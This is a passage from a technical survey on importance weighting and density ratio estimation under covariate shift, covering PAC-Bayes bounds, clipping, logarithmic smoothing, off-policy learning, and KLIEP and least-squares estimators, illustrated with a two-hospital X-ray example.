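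*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* gives another example, with a uniform source on $[0,1]$ and a target with density $-\ln x$. The weight is unbounded near zero, but its second moment is only 2. A finite second moment is still an assumption, and it fails when source and target are both normal with mean 0 and the target has at least twice the variance of the source.

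### Effective sample size

The second moment also tells us how many equally weighted examples the weighted sample is worth. Suppose that the losses have variance $\sigma^2$ and are unrelated to the weights. The weighted average $\sum w_i \ell_i / \sum w_i$ then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, given the weights. A plain average of $N$ losses has variance $\sigma^2/N$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

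$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_{i} w_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i} w_i^2}.$$

It lies between 1 and $n$. The weights average 1 under the source, so $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ in large samples, which is $e^{-\mu^2}$ in the Gaussian example:

| Shift $\mu$ | Second moment $e^{\mu^2}$ | Effective share of $n$ | Effective size when $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 78% | 7,788 |
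| 1 | 2.72 | 37% | 3,679 |
| 1.5 | 9.49 | 10.5% | 1,054 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 1.8% | 183 |

For the two hospitals, the second moment of the weights is $0.2^2/0.7 + 0.3^2/0.2 + 0.5^2/0.1 \approx 3.01$, so the archive of 10,000 X-rays has an effective sample size of about 3,325.

An effective sample size computed from the sample can be much too high under a strong shift, because the sample may not contain the inputs with the largest weights. At $\mu = 2$, half of the weights' second moment comes from inputs above 4, and about 73% of samples of 10,000 contain no such input.

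Replacing $n$ with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in an ordinary bound can make it fail more often than $\delta$ allows, and *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a work on weighting real and synthetic dialogues when training language models, warns against it. For a classifier that gets every X-ray wrong, the weighted empirical risk is the average weight in the archive, which varies around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.014. Hoeffding's inequality with $n_{\text{eff}} = 3{,}325$ in place of $n$ and $\delta = 0.05$ adds 0.021. In about 7% of archives, the sum is below the true risk of 1, which is more than the permitted 5%.

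The same work proves a PAC-Bayes bound in which $n_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $n$, up to constants, for weights fixed before the examples are drawn. This covers weights assigned to whole data sources, but not density-ratio weights, which depend on the input. If all examples come from $S$ and their weights do not depend on them, the weighted average estimates the source risk rather than the target risk.

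### Bounds that use the second moment

Corinna Cortes, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, bound the error of reweighted learning using the second moment of the weights. They express this moment through the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is $\ln \mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ and equals $\mu^2$ in the Gaussian example. For a finite set of models and bounded weights, their bound adds a term of order $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]/n}$ and a smaller one of order $B/n$. They also prove a bound for unbounded weights, but the added term shrinks only at about the rate $n^{-3/8}$. These are not PAC-Bayes bounds, because they measure complexity by the number of models or a dimension of the model class instead of a KL divergence.

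A short PAC-Bayes counterpart appears in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020), for any non-negative loss with a finite second moment. Applied to the weighted loss, it says that for any $\lambda > 0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$R_T(\rho) \le \hat R_w(\rho) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n} + \frac{\lambda}{2} M, \qquad M = \sup_h \mathbb{E}_S\big[w^2 \ell(h,z)^2\big].$$

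Only the exponential-moment step of the proof is new. For $u \ge 0$ we have $e^{-u} \le 1 - u + u^2/2$. Putting $u = \lambda w \ell$ and taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{-\lambda w \ell}\big] \le 1 - \lambda R_T(h) + \tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}M \le e^{-\lambda R_T(h) + \lambda^2 M/2}.$$

Multiplying over the $n$ independent examples shows that $\varphi(h) = \lambda n (R_T(h) - \hat R_w(h)) - \lambda^2 n M/2$ has an exponential moment of at most 1. The change of measure and Markov's inequality then apply as before. The weights need no upper limit because the bound can fail only if the estimate is too low, and a huge weighted loss only raises the estimate. An average of non-negative numbers can fall far below its expectation only if many of its terms are small.

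Losses are at most 1, so $M \le \mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, which the engineers can compute from the two input distributions. With the best $\lambda$ the excess becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}{n}}.$$

This replaces the $n$ of an unweighted bound with $n/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, but the constant is worse, so without a shift the term is about twice the ordinary complexity term. For 10,000 examples, a divergence of 50 and $\delta = 0.05$, the Gaussian example gives an excess of 0.12 at $\mu = 0.5$, 0.32 at $\mu = 1.5$ and 0.76 at $\mu = 2$. The user has to guess a good $\lambda$ beforehand, or try several values and split $\delta$ among them, which loosens the bound only slightly.

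For the two hospitals the excess is 0.179 and the bound is 0.419. That beats the square-root bound scaled by $B = 5$, which was 0.523, but not the Bernoulli-KL bound of 0.373. The figure of 3.01 allows for a model that errs everywhere, whereas for the classifier in the example the second moment of the weighted loss is only

$$0.057 \times 0.05 + 0.45 \times 0.10 + 2.5 \times 0.40 \approx 1.05.$$

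The theorem as stated does not allow 1.05, because $M$ is a supremum over all models. A small change to the proof fixes this. If $\varphi(h)$ subtracts each model's own second moment, the bound holds with the posterior average of these moments. Using 1.05 then gives 0.345, the best result so far, but computing 1.05 requires knowing how often the classifier errs in each region.

Bernstein-type bounds estimate this second moment from the labelled sample. In *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities*, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2019) prove a bound of this type whose main term contains the average squared loss on the sample. They credit Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin with the first such PAC-Bayes bound. For a weighted loss, $B$ then appears only in terms that shrink like $1/n$. In the example, $w^2\ell^2$ lies between 0 and 25, and a Bernoulli-KL bound using half of $\delta$ limits its posterior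 average to 1.68. Applying the second-moment theorem with the other half of $\delta$ gives a bound of about 0.374 on the target risk. This is practically the same as the Bernoulli-KL bound on that risk, so using the second moment brings no real gain at $B = 5$.

The second-moment bound can be tighter than the Bernoulli-KL bound when a few inputs have very large weights. Suppose a fourth group of patients supplies 1 in 10,000 X-rays at the first hospital and 1 in 200 at the second, which gives their X-rays a weight of 50. If the classifier errs on 24% of these X-rays, the target risk is still 0.24. Adding this group raises the Bernoulli-KL bound from 0.373 to 0.82, but it raises the second-moment bound, which uses $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, only from 0.419 to 0.425.

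*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) surveys the literature on losses with heavy tails. Some authors assume a bounded second moment, and Matthew Holland also assumes a bounded third moment and replaces the empirical risk with a different estimate. In *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) prove a rate that goes from $1/\sqrt{n}$ when only the second moment is bounded towards $1/n$ as the order of the bounded moment increases. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* notes that the raw second moment can be much larger than the variance, because it includes the squared mean. This matters little for heavily weighted losses, because their mean is the target risk, which is at most 1. In the example, the squared mean accounts for 0.06 of the second moment of 1.05.

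### Clipping and the missing mass

Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold $c$ with $c$. The largest weight is then $c$, so the scaled bounds apply with $c$ in place of $B$. But the clipped average estimates something smaller than the target risk, because each clipped example counts for less than it should. This is unsafe because a bound based on that average can fall below the target risk.

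The size of this error has a simple limit. Let $v$ be any weight that never exceeds the true one, $0 \le v(x) \le w(x)$. Because losses lie between 0 and 1 and $w$ averages 1,

$$R_T(h) - \mathbb{E}_S[v\,\ell] = \mathbb{E}_S[(w - v)\,\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_S[w - v] = 1 - \mathbb{E}_S[v].$$

The target risk is therefore at most the weighted risk plus one minus the mean weight. This correction is the missing mass, the share of the target distribution that the smaller weights leave out. Adding it amounts to assuming that the model errs on all of that share.

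In the three-region example, clipping at 3 changes only the weight for intensive care. The weighted risk falls to $0.01 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.16$ and the mean weight falls to 0.8, so the corrected value is $0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36$. The true bias is only 0.08, but computing it requires the error rate in intensive care.

The inequality also holds without overlap. If the first hospital had no intensive care unit, half of the target mass would be missing from its data, and the corrected value would be $0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54$. This is a loose but valid bound, whereas 0.04 would not be valid in this case.

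The bound must also include a sampling term. With clipping at 3, the Bernoulli-KL form gives $0.243 + 0.20 = 0.443$, which is worse than 0.373 without clipping. Intensive care is half of the target, and clipping discards two fifths of its weight. This adds 0.20 to the bound, more than clipping removes from the rest of it. Clipping helps when the large weights belong to a small part of the target. For the group with weight 50, clipping at 5 leaves out 0.45% of the target mass and lowers the bound from 0.82 to 0.376.

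Counting correct answers instead of errors applies the same correction with a single average over the labelled sample, without computing the mean weight. The target risk equals $1 - \mathbb{E}_S[w(1-\ell)]$, so shrinking the weights of correct answers can only raise the estimated risk, which puts the bias on the safe side. The expected value is the same as with the mean-weight correction. At a threshold of 3, the correct answers contribute 0.64, which gives an estimated risk of $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$.

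### Smoothing

Smoothing shrinks large weights gradually instead of cutting them off. Tempering, for instance, raises every weight to a power $\beta < 1$. Enabe and Provasi note that the tempered weights average less than 1 and do not correspond to the same target distribution. The missing-mass correction does not cover tempering, because tempering increases every weight below 1. The correction does cover the smoothed weight $v = w/(1 + \gamma w)$, which never exceeds $w$ or $1/\gamma$. Up to a constant factor, $v$ is the relative density ratio that *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* estimates as a bounded substitute for $w$.

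A logarithm leads to a tighter bound. Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, developed this method for judging a new decision rule from decisions that an older rule made. They use costs between $-1$ and 0, and taking the cost to be the loss minus 1 turns their estimator into a count of correct answers. Write $X_i = w(x_i)(1 - \ell(h,z_i))$ for the weighted credit that a model gets on example $i$. Its expectation is $1 - R_T(h)$. The examples are independent, so for any $\lambda > 0$

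$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n (1 + \lambda X_i)\Big] = \big(1 + \lambda(1 - R_T(h))\big)^n.$$

This is an exact formula for an exponential moment, with $\varphi(h) = \sum_i \ln(1 + \lambda X_i) - n\ln(1 + \lambda(1 - R_T(h)))$, and it needs neither $B$ nor a second moment. The usual steps, with Jensen's inequality at the end, give for every posterior

$$\ln\big(1 + \lambda(1 - R_T(\rho))\big) \ge \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\big[\ln(1 + \lambda X_i)\big] - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

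The right-hand side can be computed from the labelled sample and the known weights. For the 0–1 loss, a correct answer with weight $w$ counts as $\ln(1 + \lambda w)/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight of 0.29 becomes 0.28, a weight of 5 becomes 4.1 and a weight of 50 becomes 17.9. Sakhi and colleagues prove that the variance of the smoothed average is at most $1/(\lambda n)$, even though the logarithm is unbounded. A larger $\lambda$ makes the average less variable and more pessimistic.

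The table gives the bounds for the two hospitals with 10,000 examples, a divergence of 50 and $\delta = 0.05$. The target risk is 0.24 in both columns, and the weighted risks and the smoothed average equal their expectations.

| Bound on the target risk | Three regions | With the group of weight 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli-KL, scaled by $B$ | 0.373 | 0.824 |
| Bernoulli-KL, clipped at 3, plus missing mass | 0.443 | 0.445 |
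| Bernoulli-KL, clipped at 5, plus missing mass | 0.373 | 0.376 |
| Second moment, using $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ | 0.419 | 0.425 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.351 | 0.352 |

Logarithmic smoothing gives the tightest bound in both columns. This is one example with a well-chosen $\lambda$, but Sakhi and colleagues prove more generally that, for a fixed policy and any given $\lambda$, the logarithmic smoothing bound is never looser than their own second-moment bound with clipping or the earlier bound for implicit exploration, which adds a constant to the denominator of each weight.

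### Self-normalisation

Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of losses by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat R_{\text{sn}}(h) = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\ell(h,z_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1, and the weights need only be correct up to a constant factor. It removes all the noise from the classifier that is always wrong, whose self-normalised risk is exactly 1 in every archive. For the classifier in the example it reduces the variance by about 27%. The price is a bias, because the expectation of a ratio is not the ratio of the expectations. To leading order the bias is

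$$\frac{R_T(h)\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2] - \mathbb{E}_S[w^2\ell]}{n},$$

which is about $-0.00003$ in the example.

So the bias is hardly a problem, but the proof is. Every term now contains the sum of all the weights, so the terms are no longer independent and the usual exponential moment does not factor into a product. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári use the Efron–Stein method instead, which measures how much the whole estimate changes when one example is replaced by a fresh draw. Their bounds need no clipping. For a single fixed predictor, their guaranteed accuracy is the self-normalised accuracy minus a variance term, all multiplied by

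$$1 - \sqrt{2t/n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad t = \ln\frac{n+1}{\delta},$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the large-sample value $n/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$. For the two hospitals this factor is 0.914, so even a flawless classifier could not get a guarantee above 91% accuracy.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) compares the PAC-Bayes bound for self-normalised weighting with four bounds for ordinary weighting, on simulated problems in which a learner chooses among $K$ actions. The bounds are lower limits on the reward, so higher is better. The self-normalised bound was the lowest of the five for up to 10 actions. With more actions it was higher than two of the others, but by then it was vacuous, even though the comparison favoured it by using an estimate of the variance where a strict bound needs an upper limit. When used as a training objective, it selected a policy that earned close to the highest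 reward.

### Off-policy learning

Many of these methods come from off-policy learning, where the weights are known. For example, a recommender system receives a user's profile $x$, draws a product $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, and records whether the user clicks. Its owner wants to know how a different policy $\pi$ would have performed. The probability of a click, given the user and the product, does not depend on the policy, so this is covariate shift with the pair $(x,a)$ as the input. The density ratio is $\pi(a \mid x)/\pi_0(a \mid x)$, and the system records the denominator.

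Unlike the weights of the two hospitals, these weights depend on the predictor. A policy that often picks actions the old one rarely picked has large weights, so a single $B$ for all policies has to be as large as one over the smallest logged probability. PAC-Bayes theory handles this by treating a random policy as a posterior over deterministic rules that each pick one action per user. Each rule has weight $1/\pi_0(a \mid x)$ when it picks the logged action and 0 otherwise, and averaging over the posterior gives $\pi/\pi_0$. The prior is usually the distribution that produces the old policy, so the KL divergence favours policies near the old one.

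Ben London and Ted Sandler introduced this approach in 2019, and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) credits them with showing that it can lead to scalable training objectives. In 2023, Otmane Sakhi, Pierre Alquier and Nicolas Chopin derived bounds for clipped weights that are tight enough to minimise directly. One of these bounds also uses a control variate, a correction term that reduces the variance. The three also proved that any policy can be written as a distribution over deterministic rules.

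In their 2024 work on logarithmic smoothing, Sakhi and colleagues tested the bounds on classification datasets turned into logged decisions. In one test of a fixed policy with 256 logged decisions, the logarithmic smoothing bound was 36% away from the true value, compared with 92% for an empirical Bernstein bound with clipping and 100% for the self-normalised bound. With 16,384 decisions, the gaps were 3.5%, 14% and 26%. They also trained policies by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound in 200 scenarios. On average, the bound guaranteed 26% of the largest possible improvement over the old policy, and the new policies achieved 37%. The guarantee therefore covered about 70% of the real gain, which is far better than anything in the hospital example, but the logged probabilities were exact and the prior started from a policy that already worked.

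Later papers change the estimator or the setting. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the average of weighted rewards with the logarithm of an average of exponentials, which also damps large values, and sketches a PAC-Bayes analysis that holds once the sample is large enough. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) studies rules for assigning treatments when the recorded reward is uncertain, and shows that a Gibbs-type posterior exactly optimises its bound.

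Haddouche and Sakhi (2025), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, let the learner repeatedly deploy its policy and collect new data. They also found that the original method's variance term does not vanish even when the old policy is already optimal, because each deterministic rule still has weights of $1/\pi_0$ where it agrees with the logged action. Their adjusted estimator bounds the difference between the new policy's risk and the average risk of the earlier ones, which removes this problem when the policies approach a deterministic optimum.

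With the total number of decisions held fixed, collecting data over more rounds raised the adjusted method's average reward. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, the reward rose from 0.21 with one round to 0.56 with 100 rounds, and the best possible reward was 0.80. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, ten rounds raised it from 0.68 to 0.79. Each round collects data with a better policy, so the later weights on good actions are smaller.

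The first hospital can do something similar if its radiologists have time to label more X-rays. Another 1,000 from intensive care would make the archive 10% larger and reduce the largest weight from 5 to 2.75. The effective sample size would rise from about 3,300 to 5,700.

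## Estimating the density ratio from unlabelled data

The engineers have to estimate the density ratio before they can use any of the weighted bounds, and unlabelled X-rays from the two hospitals are enough to do so. The source X-rays used for the estimate should be separate from the $n$ labelled examples in the bound. We write $n'$ for the number of these separate source X-rays, $m$ for the number of target X-rays and $\hat w$ for the estimated ratio.

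### Why not divide two density estimates

*Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) describes the straightforward approach as estimating the two input densities separately and dividing one by the other. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016) includes a simple baseline that fits a Gaussian distribution to each sample and divides the fitted densities.

Dividing an estimated target density by an estimated source density magnifies errors where the source density is small. Suppose the source density at some input is 0.02 and the target density is 0.10, so the true weight is 5. If each estimate can be off by 0.01, the quotient can be anything from 3 to 11. Small source densities also tend to produce the largest weights, so the quotient is least reliable for the most heavily weighted examples.

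The densities can also be far more complicated than their ratio. A density for X-rays has to describe ribs, hearts, exposure times and everything else that varies between images. In the three-region example, images within a region follow the same distribution at both hospitals, so the within-region densities cancel and the ratio takes only three values. Direct methods fit the ratio as a single function, so they don't have to model the variation that the two hospitals share.

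### A classifier for source and target inputs

One direct method turns the problem into ordinary classification. The engineers pool the unlabelled X-rays, mark each with the hospital it came from, and train a classifier to output the probability $p(x)$ that an X-ray came from the target sample. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability is

$$p(x) = \frac{m\,T(x)}{m\,T(x) + n'\,S(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{n'}{m}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}.$$

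The factor $n'/m$ corrects for the sample sizes. Suppose the first hospital sets aside 10,000 X-rays and the second supplies 2,000. The pool then contains about 1,000 intensive-care images from each, so the correct $p$ for them is 0.5 and the odds $p/(1-p)$ are 1. Multiplying by $10{,}000/2{,}000$ gives the true weight of 5. Without the correction every weight would be five times too small, and the weighted risk of the classifier in the example would be 0.048 instead of 0.24.

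Enabe and Provasi trace this approach to a 1979 paper by J. A. Anderson, which assumed that the logarithm of the ratio is linear in the inputs. This assumption holds exactly in the Gaussian example, where $\ln w(x) = \mu x - \mu^2/2$, so logistic regression can recover the ratio. Modern versions replace the linear function with a neural network.

The probabilities themselves have to be accurate, which is more than most classification tasks require. With equal sample sizes, a change in $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99, but would hardly matter for guessing which hospital an X-ray came from. Overfitting is a particular danger because a network that memorises its training set gives every source X-ray in it a $p$ near 0, and so a weight near 0. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* notes that classifiers can represent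 unbounded ratios, since $p$ can come arbitrarily close to 1, but that the theory for them usually assumes a parametric form for the ratio.

### KLIEP

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, which Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues introduced in 2007, looks for weights that make the source distribution resemble the target. A candidate ratio $g$ turns $S$ into the reweighted distribution $gS$, and KLIEP minimises the KL divergence from the target to it. Since $T = wS$,

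$$\mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, gS) = \mathbb{E}_T\left[\ln\frac{w(x)}{g(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_T[\ln w(x)] - \mathbb{E}_T[\ln g(x)].$$

The first term is unknown but does not involve $g$, so, as *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (2023) explains, one can ignore it. What remains is to maximise the average of $\ln g$ over the target inputs:

$$\max_{g \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln g(x_j^T) \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'} g(x_i^S) = 1.$$

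The constraint prevents the objective from improving without limit as $g$ is scaled up, so $g$ can be large where target inputs are common only if it is small elsewhere.

The usual model is a sum $g(x) = \sum_l a_l b_l(x)$ of fixed bump-shaped functions, called kernels, with coefficients $a_l \ge 0$. This makes the problem convex, so it has no poor local optima. KLIEP is still used. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies it to old and new survey data, estimating a separate ratio for each combination of the categorical variables.

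### Least squares

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), due to Takafumi Kanamori, Shohei Hido and Sugiyama, minimises the squared distance between the candidate and the true ratio. This looks impossible, because nobody knows the true ratio. But expanding half the squared distance gives

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(g-w)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S[g^2] - \mathbb{E}_S[w\,g] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2],$$

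and by the reweighting identity the middle term is $\mathbb{E}_S[w\,g] = \mathbb{E}_T[g]$, an average over target inputs. Therefore

$$Q(g) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S[g^2] - \mathbb{E}_T[g] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S\big[(g-w)^2\big] - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2].$$

The engineers can estimate $Q(g)$ from the two samples without knowing $w$. The last term is the same for every candidate, so the $g$ with the lowest $Q$ is the one closest to $w$. If the model cannot represent $w$ exactly, the minimiser is the model's closest approximation to it.

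The unknown constant cancels when the engineers compare the values of $Q$ for two candidates, but without it they cannot tell how far either candidate is from the true ratio. In the Gaussian example at $\mu = 0.5$, the true ratio has $Q = -0.642$, and a candidate at a distance of 0.127 from it has a $Q$ only 0.008 higher. With 10,000 inputs from each distribution, the estimate of $Q$ for the true ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.011 across samples.

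With the kernel model and non-negative coefficients, LSIF is a quadratic programme. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the sign restriction and adds a penalty $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|a\|^2$ on the coefficients. Setting the derivative to zero gives a formula for the solution,

$$\hat a = (H + \tau I)^{-1} h,$$

where $H_{jl}$ is the average of $b_j b_l$ over the source inputs and $h_j$ is the average of $b_j$ over the target inputs. This requires solving one system of linear equations, which *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* contrasts with the sometimes slow optimisation of KLIEP. Some weights can come out negative, and the usual remedy is to replace them with zero.

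If the model gives each of the three regions its own weight, the classifier, KLIEP and LSIF all estimate that weight as the region's share of the target sample divided by its share of the source sample. Their estimates differ only when the model has to estimate one image's weight from other images, as it always does with real X-rays. No method makes up for missing data, and the rare group with weight 50 supplies only 1 in 10,000 source X-rays, so a source sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

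The kernel methods also depend on kernel width. On real tabular data, Enabe and Provasi found that KLIEP and uLSIF with default settings produced nearly constant ratios, which amounts to no reweighting. *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* tested four estimators, including KLIEP and the quotient of Gaussians, for choosing how strongly to regularise a model for the target. The regularisation chosen with them tended to be too weak.

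### A network with constraints

By the reweighting identity, the true ratio satisfies $\mathbb{E}_S[w f] = \mathbb{E}_T[f]$ for every function $f$ with a finite target average, including the constant $f = 1$. An estimated ratio generally violates these identities. Enabe and Provasi train a neural network on the LSIF objective and require it to satisfy the identities for a few chosen test functions $f_1, \dots, f_k$. They measure the violations by

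$$e_0 = \mathbb{E}_S[\hat w] - 1, \qquad e_j = \mathbb{E}_S[\hat w f_j] - \mathbb{E}_T[f_j],$$

with sample averages in place of the expectations. Normalisation means $e_0 = 0$, and moment matching means $e_j = 0$ for the test functions. If both hold, the reweighted source data give the right target average for every linear combination of the test functions.

To enforce the constraints, the authors use an augmented Lagrangian. The network minimises

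$$Q(\hat w) + \sum_{j=0}^{k}\Big(u_j e_j + \frac{\kappa_j}{2}\, e_j^2\Big),$$

where the $\kappa_j$ are fixed penalty strengths and the multipliers $u_j$ change during training. After each step on the network's parameters, the algorithm adds a small multiple of $e_j$ to $u_j$. A violation that persists therefore pushes its multiplier further and further until the network gives way. A squared penalty alone would need a very large $\kappa_j$ to achieve this, which makes the optimisation numerically difficult, and multipliers alone can make it unstable.

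Enabe and Provasi tested the method on the Gaussian example. They drew 10,000 inputs from each distribution at $\mu = 0.5$ and trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units for 2,000 steps. The test functions were $x$ and $x^2$. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between $\hat w$ and $w$ under the source, and had set a goal of 0.05 beforehand.

| Training | Error in the ratio |
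|---|---|
| LSIF objective only | 0.127 |
| LSIF, then rescaled to an average of 1 | 0.127 |
| With the normalisation constraint | 0.094 |
| With normalisation and moment matching | 0.080 |

The error fell from about 11% to 7% of the true ratio's root mean square, which is 1.13, but this is still short of the goal. The unconstrained network was the least accurate point by point, even though it already satisfied all three identities to within sampling error. This is possible because a few averages cannot determine a function. For example, the ratio $w(x)\,(1 + 0.16\sin 5x)$ is alternately up to 16% too high and 16% too low, with an error of 0.128, but it reproduces the normalisation and both moments to within 0.0001.

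It is therefore unclear why the constraints helped. They could rule out very little that the unconstrained fit had not already ruled out, so they may have helped mainly by changing the course of training. The unconstrained result also comes from a single random seed. Its error was lowest near step 200, at about 0.065, and then rose as the network fitted the noise in the sample. Stopping there would have given a lower error than the constrained network's final 0.080. The engineers could look for such a point by comparing $Q$ at different steps on fresh data, since the unknown constant cancels.

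Training was also sensitive to the multipliers' step sizes. It was stable when the normalisation multiplier's step size was 0.1, but at 1 or more the ratio collapsed or exploded and the error exceeded 1.

A further test compared weighted risks with their known target values for five linear predictors, two sizes of shift and ten seeds. All 100 estimates were within the preset tolerance of three or four standard errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss was always a multiple of $x^2$, which was one of the test functions, so the moment constraint alone was enough to make the weighted risk accurate. The 0–1 loss of an X-ray classifier is not a combination of a few functions chosen in advance, so the accuracy of the ratio itself matters.

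At larger shifts the network failed in a different way: it underfitted the largest weights, which it had been expected to exaggerate. At $\mu = 1.5$ and $\mu = 2$ the average squared weight was between 26% and 87% below its true value, depending on the shift and the variant. This makes the estimate look safer than it is. At $\mu = 2$ the estimated weights implied an effective sample size of 4.3% of the sample, while the true figure is 1.8%. Penalising large weights, the planned remedy for instability, would make the underfitting worse. The paper suggests a larger network, longer training or a different parametrisation instead.

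### Convergence rates for unbounded ratios

A network that underfits at 10,000 inputs might still approach the true density ratio as the sample size grows. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* proves that a three-step kernel estimator of unbounded ratios converges.

It starts from the relative density ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of the two distributions. For a mixing share $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

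$$r_\alpha(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\alpha\,w(x) + 1 - \alpha}.$$

This never exceeds $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, weights of 5, 50 and 99 become 1.67, 1.96 and 1.98. The method estimates $r_\alpha$ with kernels, whose functions are all bounded and so could never match an unbounded $w$. It then truncates the estimate just below $1/\alpha$ and converts it back with

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\hat r_\alpha(x)}{1 - \alpha\,\hat r_\alpha(x)}.$$

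The truncation is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors. In the example with $\alpha = 1/2$, an error of 0.02 in $r_\alpha$ can turn a weight of 50 into one of 99. The truncation caps the weights at $D$, which grows slowly with the sample size.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. The moment $\mathbb{E}_S[w^k]$ must be finite for some $k > 2$, and the relative ratio must be smooth enough for the kernel to represent it, to a degree measured by an index $s \ge 1/2$. The inputs must also lie in a compact space, a condition that the Gaussian example does not meet. The earlier example with a uniform source and a target density of $-\ln x$ on $[0,1]$ does have finite moments of every order. Given $N$ inputs from each distribution, and $N$ large enough, the error satisfies with probability at least $1-\delta$

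$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(\hat w - w)^2\big]} \le C\, N^{-\frac{s}{2s+1}\left(1 - \frac{4}{k}\right)} \ln\frac{18}{\delta}.$$

The moment assumption allows any $k$ above 2, but the exponent shows that the right side shrinks only if $k$ exceeds 4. If all moments are finite and $s = 1$, the error falls at a rate close to $N^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many X-rays. With $k = 8$ the rate is $N^{-1/6}$, and halving the error takes 64 times as many.

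Other recent results for unbounded ratios limit the error only on average over samples, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound needs a statement that holds with high probability. But $C$ depends on the unknown ratio, so the engineers cannot use the theorem to calculate a number to add to their bound.

The same work also studies kernel regression with the estimated weights, and its analysis requires more data to estimate an unbounded ratio than to fit the regression. To get close to the best possible rate whatever the smoothness of the regression function, it requires about $n^{1 + 1/(2s)}$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, again with all moments finite. For $n = 10{,}000$ labelled examples and $s = 1$, this is a million, ignoring constants.

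Similar results exist for neural networks. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses least-squares ratio estimation with networks, for bounded and unbounded ratios. The proof for bounded ratios separates finite-sample error from the error due to the network's limited ability to represent the ratio. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) gives a rate for networks that estimate the relative ratio. The rate depends on a smoothness index and not directly on the input dimension, although a ratio that varies in many directions generally has a lower index.

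### Ratios in learned features

The density ratio is very hard to estimate for images because they have so many dimensions. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) first use labelled source data to train a network that reduces each input $x$ to a short vector of features $\psi(x)$. They then estimate the ratio between the source and target feature distributions by training a classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs. Finally, they fit a weighted predictor on a separate part of the labelled data.

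The ratio of features has a simple relation to the ratio of inputs. For any function $f$ of the features,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x) f(\psi(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_T\big[f(\psi(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_S\big[w_\psi(\psi(x)) f(\psi(x))\big],$$

where $w_\psi$ is the density ratio of the features. So $w_\psi(u)$ is the average of $w(x)$ over all source inputs with features $u$. Averaging cannot increase the largest weight or the second moment.

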